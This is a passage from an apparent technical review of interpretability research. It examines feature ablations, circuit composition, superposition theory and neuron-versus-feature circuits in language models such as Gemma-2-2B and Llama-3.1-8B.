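- five transformations of 8 verbs, such as the past tense, an antonym or the first letter

To find the groups, they took the five strongest features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 over the tokens of the prompt. They then dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected set of remaining features as a candidate group. Finally, they picked groups by hand to represent each concept and relation, partly by removing candidates and looking at how the model's answers changed. Feature labels were little help in picking groups. For example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a feature whose label mentioned Spain.

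Suppose the question asks for the capital of China. Removing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group changed the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". Replacing the capital group with the language group gave "Chinese", and making both changes gave "English", Nigeria's official language. These are the average success rates:

| Questions | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
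|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries were similar in the larger Gemma-2-9B. If the two changes succeeded or failed independently, both would work 96% × 93% = 89% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. For translation, the same calculation gives about 74%, and the combined change worked somewhat less often than that.

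Removing a group also had little effect on the model's answers to most other questions. With country groups removed, the model still answered every question about other countries and relations correctly and got 93% of translations right. The verb groups, which were harder to recombine, were also less specific. Removing them reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

The pattern of successes suggests that the groups' effects may simply add. Deng and colleagues describe the country and translation groups as promoting words that are related to a concept or that suit a relation. If one group raises the logits of words connected with Nigeria and another raises the logits of languages, the sum alone can give a Nigerian language the highest logit. Addition would not work for antonyms, because which words are antonyms depends on the concept. Attempts to switch the relation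 to synonym, antonym or past tense never succeeded, while switching to the first letter, which has a small set of possible answers, worked 81% of the time. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that the model applied a relation to a new concept.

The answers weren't new either, since Gemma-2-2B could already name Nigeria's language, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku could already name the capital of California. The Nigeria group also came from prompts about capital, currency and language. A stricter test would choose the group using only prompts about capital and currency, then try it on language, so that the tested combination played no part in choosing the group. This might well succeed, since the capital prompts and the currency prompts gave identical groups for China.

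Deng and colleagues' feature edits also have a technical problem, because they replace the activation at each layer with the decoder's output, which drops the error term. Dropping it could cause some of the change in the model's answers. It can't easily explain why the answer became "Abuja" in particular, but it could account for some of the failures and some of the damage to answers to other questions.

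### Combining two circuits

Another way to test recombination is to merge two circuits and see whether the merged circuit can do a third task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) did this in *Circuit Compositions* with a small model of about 58 million parameters, which they trained to edit strings of symbols. Their circuits consist of neuron activations, so the results concern whether circuits can combine, not whether sparse autoencoder features are the parts that combine.

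For each of ten string operations, researchers found a circuit, a set of neurons that could do the operation while every other neuron was held at its average value. They then combined pairs of circuits by keeping all the neurons from both. Given the string ABC, "repeat" produces ABCABC, "reverse" produces CBA and "echo" produces ABCC. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do echo, but the combined circuit got it right 78% of the time.

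But merging circuits also lowered accuracy on the original operations. The repeat circuit's accuracy at copying a string fell from 90% to 80% after the merger. Joining the circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols gave 33% accuracy on a third operation, but accuracy on reversing fell from 96% to 45%. If the circuits were independent modules, adding one should not have disrupted the other this much.

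The model was also trained on the echo operation. Merging two circuits restores more of a network that could already do the task, so the merger might have happened to bring back the missing neurons. Adding the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit would help rule this out. The result is still suggestive, because the merged circuit did a task that neither original circuit could do alone.

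### Features that make sense only together

If groups of features work better than single ones, the groups may be more natural parts of the model. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B by scoring each pair of features with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. Removing the links between low-scoring pairs left small clusters of features that tend to be active together.

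One cluster in the first layer of GPT-2 small has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth feature that, examined alone, looks like a second feature for Tuesday. But the model has separate tokens for "Friday" with and without a space in front, and the eighth feature activates alongside the Friday feature when there is no space. It does the same for other days, so labeling it "Tuesday" captures its most obvious examples but misses its role in the cluster.

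A cluster of features in Gemma-2-2B represents quantities in a more graded way. One feature is strongest on "some of" and another on "all of". Both are active on phrases in between, but the "some of" feature is stronger on "many of" and the "all of" feature is stronger on "almost all of". Here the features' separate labels do predict what the combination means. Clarke and colleagues conclude that most features in such clusters can still be understood individually.

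These clusters show which features are active together, but not how the model uses them. If the eighth day feature modifies the others, its effect on the output should depend on which day feature is active. Ablating the two features separately and together would test this. The clusters also become smaller and rarer as the autoencoder grows. As in the earlier example of coloured shapes, a larger autoencoder may use one feature where a smaller one uses two, so the composition may come from how the autoencoder describes the model, not from the model's computation.

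### Adding products to the decoder

A standard autoencoder can represent a combination only as a sum of features or as a feature of its own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks", which means more than a star and coffee mentioned together. Their autoencoder adds a direction for each pair of features, with a strength that depends on the product of the two activations:

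x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + terms for triples

Here bᵢⱼ is the direction for the pair of features i and j, and λ₂ is a learned weight. The autoencoder builds the pair directions from a small shared set, so the decoder needs few extra parameters.

With this decoder, even the reconstruction is no longer additive. Suppose the star feature has activation 2 and the coffee feature has activation 3. The pair contributes 6λ₂b to the reconstruction, where b is the pair's direction. Removing either feature removes this term, so adding the two separate edits counts it twice. A feature's contribution therefore depends on which others are active, which makes it harder to say what ablating a single feature should remove.

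The evidence that models need these products is mixed. The new autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, so the products were not obviously needed for reconstruction. The new autoencoders did make it easier to identify a text's category from a single feature. With TopK autoencoders, the average score rose from 67% to 78% in GPT-2 small but only from 67.7% to 68.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Koromilas and colleagues also had a language model rate how well 70,000 of the learned pairs matched a combination of their two features, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1.

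They argue that the pairs capture more than words that often occur together, because the strength of a pair's weights correlated only weakly (0.06) with how often its features were active together. They report a correlation of 0.82 for ordinary autoencoders, but this figure uses the covariance of the activations, which largely measures how often features occur together. The similarity between the features' directions would be a fairer comparison because, like the pair weights, it depends only on the decoder.

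A steering test in GPT-2 small added pairs of single-feature directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, without the pair direction bᵢⱼ, so it doesn't test the products directly. Adding the "canada" and "oil" directions made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". In 21 of 27 such combinations, the new autoencoder's directions promoted the intended word better than an ordinary autoencoder's. Training with products may have produced better single-feature directions, and the test shows that adding two of these can promote a combined concept.

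### Are groups the right unit?

Groups of features could be modular even if single features are not, provided each of the model's parts is spread over several features. In the country questions, Deng and colleagues compared their groups with the single most influential feature for each concept and relation. Single features succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, while the groups succeeded 96%, 93% and 90% of the time. They conclude that concepts are distributed over groups of features.

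The groups clearly give better control than single features, but single features already account for most of the success. The groups span many layers, and the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next. Some of the China features may therefore represent the same property, found again by each layer's autoencoder, like the chain of Copenhagen features in one of the attribution graphs. Editing a group would then work better because it changes the property at more layers, not because the property has several parts. Comparing these groups with groups of features from a single layer would help separate the two explanations.

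The SAR results are also evidence against the view that single features are the wrong unit, at least within one layer. Their effects were closer to additive than those of rotated mixtures in all 18 comparisons, which we would not expect if the features were arbitrary pieces of larger groups. Some features may be good units, while others, like the eighth day feature, may make sense only with their neighbours.

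Ma and colleagues' method could test proposed groups directly, by keeping or removing each group as a whole. Suppose the response is:

g = (A₁ AND A₂) + (B₁ AND B₂)

Treating the four features separately gives a SAR of 1/3. If we group A₁ with A₂ and B₁ with B₂, the response is 2 when both groups are present, 1 when only one is and 0 when neither is, so SAR falls to 0. If we wrongly group A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, the response is 2 when both groups are present and 0 otherwise, so SAR stays at 1/3. A fall in SAR is evidence for a particular grouping if the groups are small and the result holds on new prompts. Putting every feature into one group would also give a SAR of 0, but would not be evidence of modularity.

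## How does the superposition account say models pack computation into neurons?

According to the superposition account, a model spreads each computation over many neurons and uses each neuron in many computations. Removing one neuron should then slightly weaken thousands of results, while removing the direction that carries one result can leave the others almost intact. A feature can therefore appear modular in an ablation test even if the model computes it with neurons shared by nearly all its other computations.

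The account has to explain both how a network stores many properties of its input and how it computes new ones from them. ("Property" again means something the network itself represents, as opposed to an autoencoder's feature.)

### Storing more properties than dimensions

A layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the layer stores each property i along a direction wᵢ of length one, and that fᵢ is the property's strength on the current input. The activation vector is then h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ, and taking its dot product with wᵢ gives:

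wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The sum covers every other property j. It is called interference, and it comes from properties whose directions overlap with wᵢ. If F directions share d dimensions and F is larger than d, their average squared overlap is at least:

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, this is about 0.009, so the typical overlap is at least 0.095.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that random directions already come very close to the minimum interference, so low interference is not evidence that training has found a clever arrangement. They also measured 40 published sets of directions, including 24 from sparse autoencoders, and found interference between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum even with the best linear readout.

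Interference is tolerable when properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. In a very small example from Shi and colleagues, two on-off properties, f₁ and f₂, share one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both properties are present, because h is then 0 and both are read as absent. If each property is independently present on 10% of inputs, the total squared error averages 0.02. Storing only the first property and always guessing that the second is absent gives an average error of 0.1. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout leaves half of each property's variance unexplained, however rare the properties are.

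Some combinations of properties can't be recovered by any readout. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can store three properties perfectly as long as only one is present at a time. If all three are present with equal strength, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none is present.

In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of properties into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. With five properties and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important properties, along perpendicular directions, when the properties were usually present. As the properties became sparser, meaning more often absent, it stored four in opposite pairs, and eventually all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important properties and describes an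 intermediate stage in which the stored directions already overlap but the network still drops some properties.

Overlapping directions also create connections that have no function. If a later part of the model reads along one direction, it receives a little of every property whose direction overlaps with that one. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such connections a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general rather than on one prompt. They say avoiding these connections was the main reason for developing attribution graphs.

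### Computing absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which could be positive or negative, because a network that only reconstructs its input doesn't compute anything new. If each neuron handles only one input, this task takes two neurons per input, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). When the inputs were sparse, the trained network used fewer neurons than inputs by using the same neurons for several of them.

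The network limited interference partly through inhibition. Suppose one neuron adds the strengths of properties a and b and passes the total to the output for a. If only b is present, with strength 1, that output wrongly receives 1. A second neuron that responds to b can subtract 2. Subtracting more than 1 does no harm here because the output's ReLU turns the resulting −1 into 0. The correction fails only when both properties are present, which is rare for sparse properties. The output is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 instead of 1.

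### Computing 499,500 ANDs with 2,000 neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute far more results than it has neurons. Its main example is the AND of every pair of on-off inputs. As in the earlier toy case, one neuron can compute a single AND as ReLU(a + b − 1). But with a separate neuron for each pair, 1,000 inputs would require 499,500 neurons.

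The alternative is to connect neurons to inputs at random. Suppose there are 2,000 neurons, and each connects to each of 1,000 inputs with probability 0.1. Every neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are on. A typical neuron has 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs. A neuron connects to both inputs in a given pair with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so about 20 neurons connect to both. Averaging those 20 neurons gives the pair's AND.

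The following table shows the typical reading for the AND of a and b:

| Inputs that are on | Correct answer | Average of the 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| a and an unrelated input c | 0 | 0.1 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1.1 |
| c and another unrelated input d | 0 | 0.01 |

The error is 0.1 because c connects to about 2 of the 20 neurons. When a and c are on, those two neurons output 1 and the other 18 output 0, so the average is 0.1.

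A cutoff of 0.5 gives the right answer in all five cases, but the method fails if many inputs are on. With input a and nine unrelated inputs on, the typical reading is 0.9, almost as high as for a true AND. Random connections also make readings less reliable for some pairs than others. About eight of the 499,500 pairs will share four neurons or fewer by chance, so a single badly placed connection can distort their readings.

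Hänni and colleagues prove that the error becomes as small as desired in a large enough network, provided the number of active inputs stays fixed. The proof doesn't cover a network this small, because it uses a connection probability of (log m)²/√d for m inputs and d neurons, which would be greater than 1 here. Shi and colleagues point out that one factor in the required width is already about 25 billion for a million inputs. The proof therefore shows that the method works in principle, but not how many neurons a real model would need.

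The same paper proves that an untrained layer with random weights makes every AND readable if it is wide enough. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a model may not use every property or sparse autoencoder feature that researchers can read from its activations.

### What ablations would show in this network

In the 2,000-neuron network, removing one neuron weakens about 4,950 ANDs by roughly 5% each, because each loses one of its 20 neurons. Typically, none of them falls below the cutoff of 0.5, so the neuron would seem to do nothing if we measured only accuracy. Measuring small changes would reveal its slight effect on thousands of ANDs.

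The AND of a and b also has its own direction in the space of neuron activations, with a 1 at each of its 20 neurons and a 0 everywhere else. An ideal sparse autoencoder would learn this direction as a feature. Suppose that a, b and c are on, so that the readings for the AND of a and b and the AND of a and c are both 1.1. Ablating the feature by subtracting its direction lowers the reading for a and b to 0.1, which removes that result almost completely. The reading for a and c falls only to 1.0, its correct value, because the two ANDs share about two neurons.

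We could also remove all 20 neurons. The average losses are:

| What we remove | AND of a and b | ANDs that share one input with it | Other ANDs | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of its 20 neurons | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | Any |
| All 20 neurons | 100% | 10% | 1% | Any |
| Its direction | 100% | 10% | 1% | Only those with a and b on |

Removing the direction has about the same effect on each AND as removing the 20 neurons, but only when a and b are both on. If each of the 1,000 inputs is on with probability 0.002, both are on in 4 cases in a million, and the feature is inactive in all the others.

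Clean feature ablations are therefore compatible with heavy sharing of neurons. The network has no neurons dedicated to the AND of a and b, since every neuron that computes it also contributes to thousands of other ANDs. We can still edit the activations to switch off one result and leave the rest nearly unchanged, so the network is modular in that sense. But it isn't modular under edits to its weights, because changing how those 20 neurons work would disturb everything else they compute.

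Even in this network, ablating some features would do widespread damage. Removing input a, for example, eliminates all 999 ANDs that depend on it. We should therefore expect clean ablations only for features that few later computations use.

### Correcting errors between layers

A reading of 1.1 instead of 1 does little harm by itself, but the error grows when later layers compute with it. The AND of two inputs that both read 1.1 is 1.1 + 1.1 − 1 = 1.2. Combining two such results the same way gives 1.4, and the next step gives 1.8. The error doubles at each step, so a deep network needs a way to remove it.

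Hänni and colleagues remove it by rounding. Two ReLUs are enough to round a value to 0 or 1:

round(x) = 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

The function returns 0 for any input below 1/3 and 1 for any input above 2/3, so 0.1 becomes 0 and 1.1 becomes 1. Their correction layers apply a longer version of this function to properties in superposition. Each layer reads every property from the noisy activations, writes it to a new random set of neurons and rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. This fails if interference shifts a value by more than 1/3, or if so many active properties share a neuron that their total falls outside −2 to 2.

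Error correction would also change the results of ablations. Removing one neuron lowers an AND from 1 to 0.95, and the next correction layer would restore it to 1. The neuron would then seem to have no effect on later layers, even though it contributes to thousands of ANDs. Similarly, weakening a feature from 1 to 0.8 would have no effect, but weakening it to 0.2 would have the same effect as removing it.

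Attribution patching would be especially misleading here because the rounding function is flat around 1, like the readout that levels off in the earlier example. It is uncertain whether language models contain such rounding layers. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence that they do from GPT-2 small, whose output changes little when its activations change slightly.

### How much can a layer compute?

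The number of dimensions a layer needs to store properties grows only with the logarithm of the number of properties, as long as the number present at once stays fixed. Computation needs many more neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives the first lower bound on how many, by counting the possible tasks.

Suppose we want one network design that can output any list of a million ANDs in any order just by changing its weights. A million outputs have 1,000,000! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least 18.5 million bits to tell them apart. A layer with n neurons has n² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are both fixed, computing m′ outputs therefore takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n outputs. The bound still holds if the network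 gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, up to half.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to this limit. These are the main results, ignoring constant factors and, for Hänni and colleagues, logarithms as well:

| Source | Task | Neurons per layer | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | Every pairwise AND of m inputs | √m | One layer, fixed number of active inputs, small errors allowed |
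| Hänni and colleagues | Any sparse on-off circuit of width m | m^(2/3) | Few active values at every step, twice the circuit's depth, failure on a tiny share of inputs |
| Adler and Shavit | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | √m′ × log m′ | At most two active inputs, fixed number of layers, no errors |
| Adler and Shavit (lower bound) | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | At least √(m′ log m′) | Fixed number of layers and bits per weight |

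In all four rows, the inputs can be in superposition. The second row means that a network of width d can emulate sparse circuits of width about d^(3/2). If d is 10,000, the circuit can have about a million values at each step. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

The network in the first row can use fewer neurons than the lower bound allows because computing every pairwise AND is a single fixed task. The weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. The 2,000-neuron network has 2 million possible connections between inputs and neurons, which can hold at most 2 million bits, but specifying an arbitrary order for its 499,500 outputs would take about 8.7 million. In this network, the readouts determine which output is which, using about 10 million connections that the count of 2,000 neurons doesn't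 include.

A cutoff of 0.5 turns any reading with an error below 0.5 into an exact answer. Shi and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the bounds differ because Adler and Shavit require exact answers while Hänni and colleagues allow small errors.

The constructions also share neurons in different ways. Hänni and colleagues give each input a random set of neurons and find each AND where its two inputs' sets overlap. For most ANDs, Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own random set, called an output channel, and send both of its inputs there. Output channels work well when each input contributes to few outputs, but an input that contributes to many would activate too many channels and cause too much interference. Their network therefore uses other methods for inputs that contribute to more than m′^(1/4) outputs. In the example with 499,500 ANDs, that limit is about 27,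 and every input exceeds it because each contributes to 999 outputs.

The formulas don't reliably show which construction would be smaller in practice. For a million outputs, √m′ × log₂ m′ is about 20,000 and m′^(2/3) is 10,000, even though the first formula grows more slowly. The constants and logarithms these figures leave out could easily reverse the comparison.

Adler and Shavit, like Hänni and colleagues, assume that properties are either on or off and are rarely active. The resources Adler and Shavit's construction needs grow exponentially with the number of active inputs. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of a real model's properties are rarely active. Real properties may also vary continuously.

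### Do small trained networks compute this way?

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Finding neurons that respond to several properties doesn't prove that a trained model uses superposition either. If two properties have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both properties, but nothing is in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues also found that neurons can end up responding to several properties because of how the network happened to be initialised, even when it is wide enough to give each property its own neuron.

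Better evidence comes from networks that have to compute more functions than they have neurons. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to output ReLU(f) for each of 100 sparse inputs f. Braun and colleagues trained one that beat the obvious strategy of handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest, and took this as a sign of computation in superposition. But Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network's design had added a linear mixture of the inputs to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

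Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the target without the mixture. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network shared its neurons. Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 inputs. They also moved one input's pattern of activity to another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output then switched to the second input.

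This is good evidence that training can produce a shared code like the one in the AND construction. It doesn't confirm the full construction, because the network has a single layer, no error correction and continuous values instead of on-off ones. Its outputs also averaged only about 81% of the correct size.

The choice of loss had a similarly large effect in the 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained. Networks trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum possible interference, while those trained with a fourth-power loss stayed within 0.02% of the minimum. A model's training objective may therefore affect whether it computes in superposition at all, and results from one objective may not carry over to another.

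Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found that output channels also arise in training, in two-layer networks trained on sparse pairwise ANDs. But *Computation in Superposition*, a post about small networks that memorise the names of eight athletes, reports that trained networks can mix superposition with encodings that avoid it. One handmade encoding that avoids superposition stores any number of name pairs with only two neurons, so a network that does a lot with few neurons isn't necessarily using superposition.

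## Do the ablation results support the superposition account?

The ablation results fit the superposition account, but most of them fit rival accounts nearly as well. The superposition account claims that a model's useful units are directions and that the model computes them with shared neurons. Ablating features mainly tests the first claim. The clearest challenge to the second is that circuits of neurons can be about as small and faithful as circuits of features.

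### What each view predicts

Features can be modular even when they share neurons, as they do in the AND network. Competing accounts disagree with the superposition account about what the units of computation are. Neurons may already be good units, in which case researchers don't need autoencoders. The units may instead be groups of features or subspaces with several dimensions, so that a single direction is only part of a unit. Or researchers may need to study the weights instead of the activations, because the weights do the computing and the activations are only the results.

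| View | Removing one feature | Removing one neuron | Removing two features | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, with shared neurons | Harms one behaviour, if few later computations use the feature | Slightly weakens many unrelated behaviours | Losses add up unless both feed the same computation | Fewer features than neurons |
| Neurons | Partly disrupts the functions of several neurons | Harms a few related behaviours | Losses interact where the features share neurons | About as few neurons as features |
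| Groups or subspaces | Removes or distorts part of a unit | Slightly weakens many behaviours | Strong interaction within a group, little between groups | Fewest parts when features are grouped |
| Components of the weights | Removes a result but leaves the mechanism in place | Damages parts of several mechanisms | Depends on which mechanisms read both features | Fewest parts when the weights are split up |

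Earlier results are mixed. The effects of learned features are closer to additive than those of rotated mixtures, which favours single features over groups. But neuron circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific to their tasks as feature circuits, which seems to favour neurons.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neuron and feature circuits in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same four kinds of subject–verb agreement sentence as Marks and colleagues. For each kind, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring units and tested them on 40 new pairs. The same neuron at two token positions counted as two units.

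They calculated faithfulness as before, using the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They measured completeness, the performance left after ablating the circuit, on the same scale, so an ideal circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

About 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position. Circuits of LlamaScope features for the MLP outputs needed a similar number of units. Two changes account for the difference from the Pythia-70M result, where neuron circuits had seemed to need about 15 times as many nodes as feature circuits.

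The comparison between features and neurons depends first on what counts as a neuron. An MLP multiplies its input by one or more matrices, applies a nonlinear function at each neuron, and multiplies the result by a final matrix. Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the output, after that final matrix. These are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. Using the neurons' activations, before the final matrix, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A poor baseline therefore probably explains much of the apparent advantage of features in earlier work.

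The second change is the scoring method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits, but relevance patching closed the gap. Relevance patching treats attention patterns, the rescaling of the residual stream and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants. This reduces a Llama neuron to a product of two numbers that depend on the input. If these are 3 and 4, the activation is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 twice, for a total of 24. Relevance patching halves the scores so that they add up to the activation.

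### How much depends on these choices?

The neuron result is fairly robust. It also held when the researchers scored units without the altered prompts, and when they replaced ablated units with zero instead of the mean. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, circuits built from neuron activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates. They came close to circuits built from GemmaScope features, although it is less clear than in Llama that the two are equal.

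The comparison favours features in one respect, because a feature circuit could include an error term as a single node. But relevance patching helped features less than it helped neurons. It slightly improved circuits of MLP features but not those of residual stream features.

The scores also overstate how complete the circuits are. Only MLP neurons counted as units, so the attention layers kept running and could still carry information between tokens. The connections weren't sparse either. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They removed a neuron only when it lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections, so the test is weak evidence about individual connections.

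A second experiment used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B passed the threshold. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name capitals of other states.

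Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network spreads every function evenly over many neurons.

The other neurons have less clear-cut roles. The 23 in the diagram are only 9% of those that passed the threshold, and the researchers chose them partly for their descriptions. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". These neurons seem to contribute to the answer but also have other or broader roles, as we would expect if the model uses the same neurons for different computations.

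### Do small neuron circuits count against superposition?

Small neuron circuits are stronger evidence against the need for autoencoders than against superposition. In the AND network, a researcher who studied a few ANDs would find a small, specific circuit of about 20 neurons for each, even though every neuron also contributes to thousands of other ANDs.

The researcher would also find almost no overlap, because two unrelated ANDs share only 20 × 20/2,000 = 0.2 neurons on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, two random sets of 200 neurons at the same token position would share about 0.09 neurons. Studying a handful of tasks can't show whether their neurons also serve thousands of other computations. For the same reason, the similar specificity of neuron and feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B is weak evidence that neurons have dedicated functions.

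Shi and colleagues define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and a decoder can still read each feature back. Circuit size isn't part of this definition, and a small neuron circuit is compatible with both conditions.

The results weaken one common argument for autoencoders, that neuron circuits are too large to study. They also suggest that some functions depend heavily on single neurons. Common functions might have their own neurons while rarer ones share. That would still be superposition, but researchers who study only common behaviours would see little sign of it.

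### Features that form a circle

Single directions may also be too small a unit. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, a location feature could split into independent parts for latitude and longitude, and a dog breed feature could split into separate directions for different breeds, because a token usually refers to only one. A circle doesn't split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both nonzero.

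Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder features with similar directions and found that days of the week and months were arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's point on a circle and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. The plane therefore carried most of the information the models used about the day.

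They fitted these planes directly to the models' activations, but a plane built from autoencoder features also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it gave the new answer an average advantage of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for the directly fitted plane. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the advantage was 2.32 for the autoencoder's plane and about zero for the directly fitted one. Together, the features spanned the right subspace, even if no single feature was a complete unit.

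Ablating one of these features could still seem to affect only one day. If the autoencoder has a feature for each day, removing the Monday feature on "Monday" moves the activation to the centre of the circle, where it represents no particular day, and removing it on most other days does nothing. But Mistral 7B represents "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday. If the autoencoder represents that point as 0.6 of Monday plus 0.5 of Tuesday, removing the Monday feature leaves a weaker Tuesday. The answer might then shift by a day instead of disappearing. Engels and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because they intervened on whole planes.

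It is unclear how common such units are. The circles for days, months and years ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on a measure of irreducibility, but the researchers found few other groups they could interpret. Finding a circle in a model also doesn't show that the model uses it for a particular task. GPT-2 has a circle for days but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B.

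These results challenge the assumption that every feature is a single direction more than they challenge superposition. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of vectors from many small, nearly perpendicular subspaces, with single directions as a special case.

### Readable features in untrained models

Autoencoders can find readable features even in language models with random weights. While Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including randomised versions. Another language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to predict which tokens activated them.

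The labels were often about as accurate for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Accuracy was near chance in a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise each time it appeared. The autoencoders evidently needed consistent input vectors to produce features that could be labeled accurately, but they didn't need a trained model.

One possible explanation is that the input is already in superposition and the network passes this structure on. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ. Multiplying it by any matrix W, even a random one, gives:

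Wx = Σᵢ fᵢ(Wdᵢ)

The result is again a sum of a few directions from a large set. An autoencoder could recover those directions even though the network has computed nothing useful. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, so both processes may contribute.

Removing a feature from an untrained model should change later activations and perhaps the logits, but it can't destroy an ability the model lacks. Heap and colleagues didn't ablate features, but their results suggest that studies measuring ablation effects by KL divergence or logit changes should include a random model as a control. This control matters most for single-word features, because features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

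### Training models with few connections

If features share neurons because sharing is efficient, making sharing harder should make neurons correspond more closely to single features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

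Researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same training loss. Removing the circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The string-closing circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections, is a clear example of individual neurons composing in series. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single quotes. An attention head then copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string.

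Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for a circuit than reproducing the behaviour used to find it.

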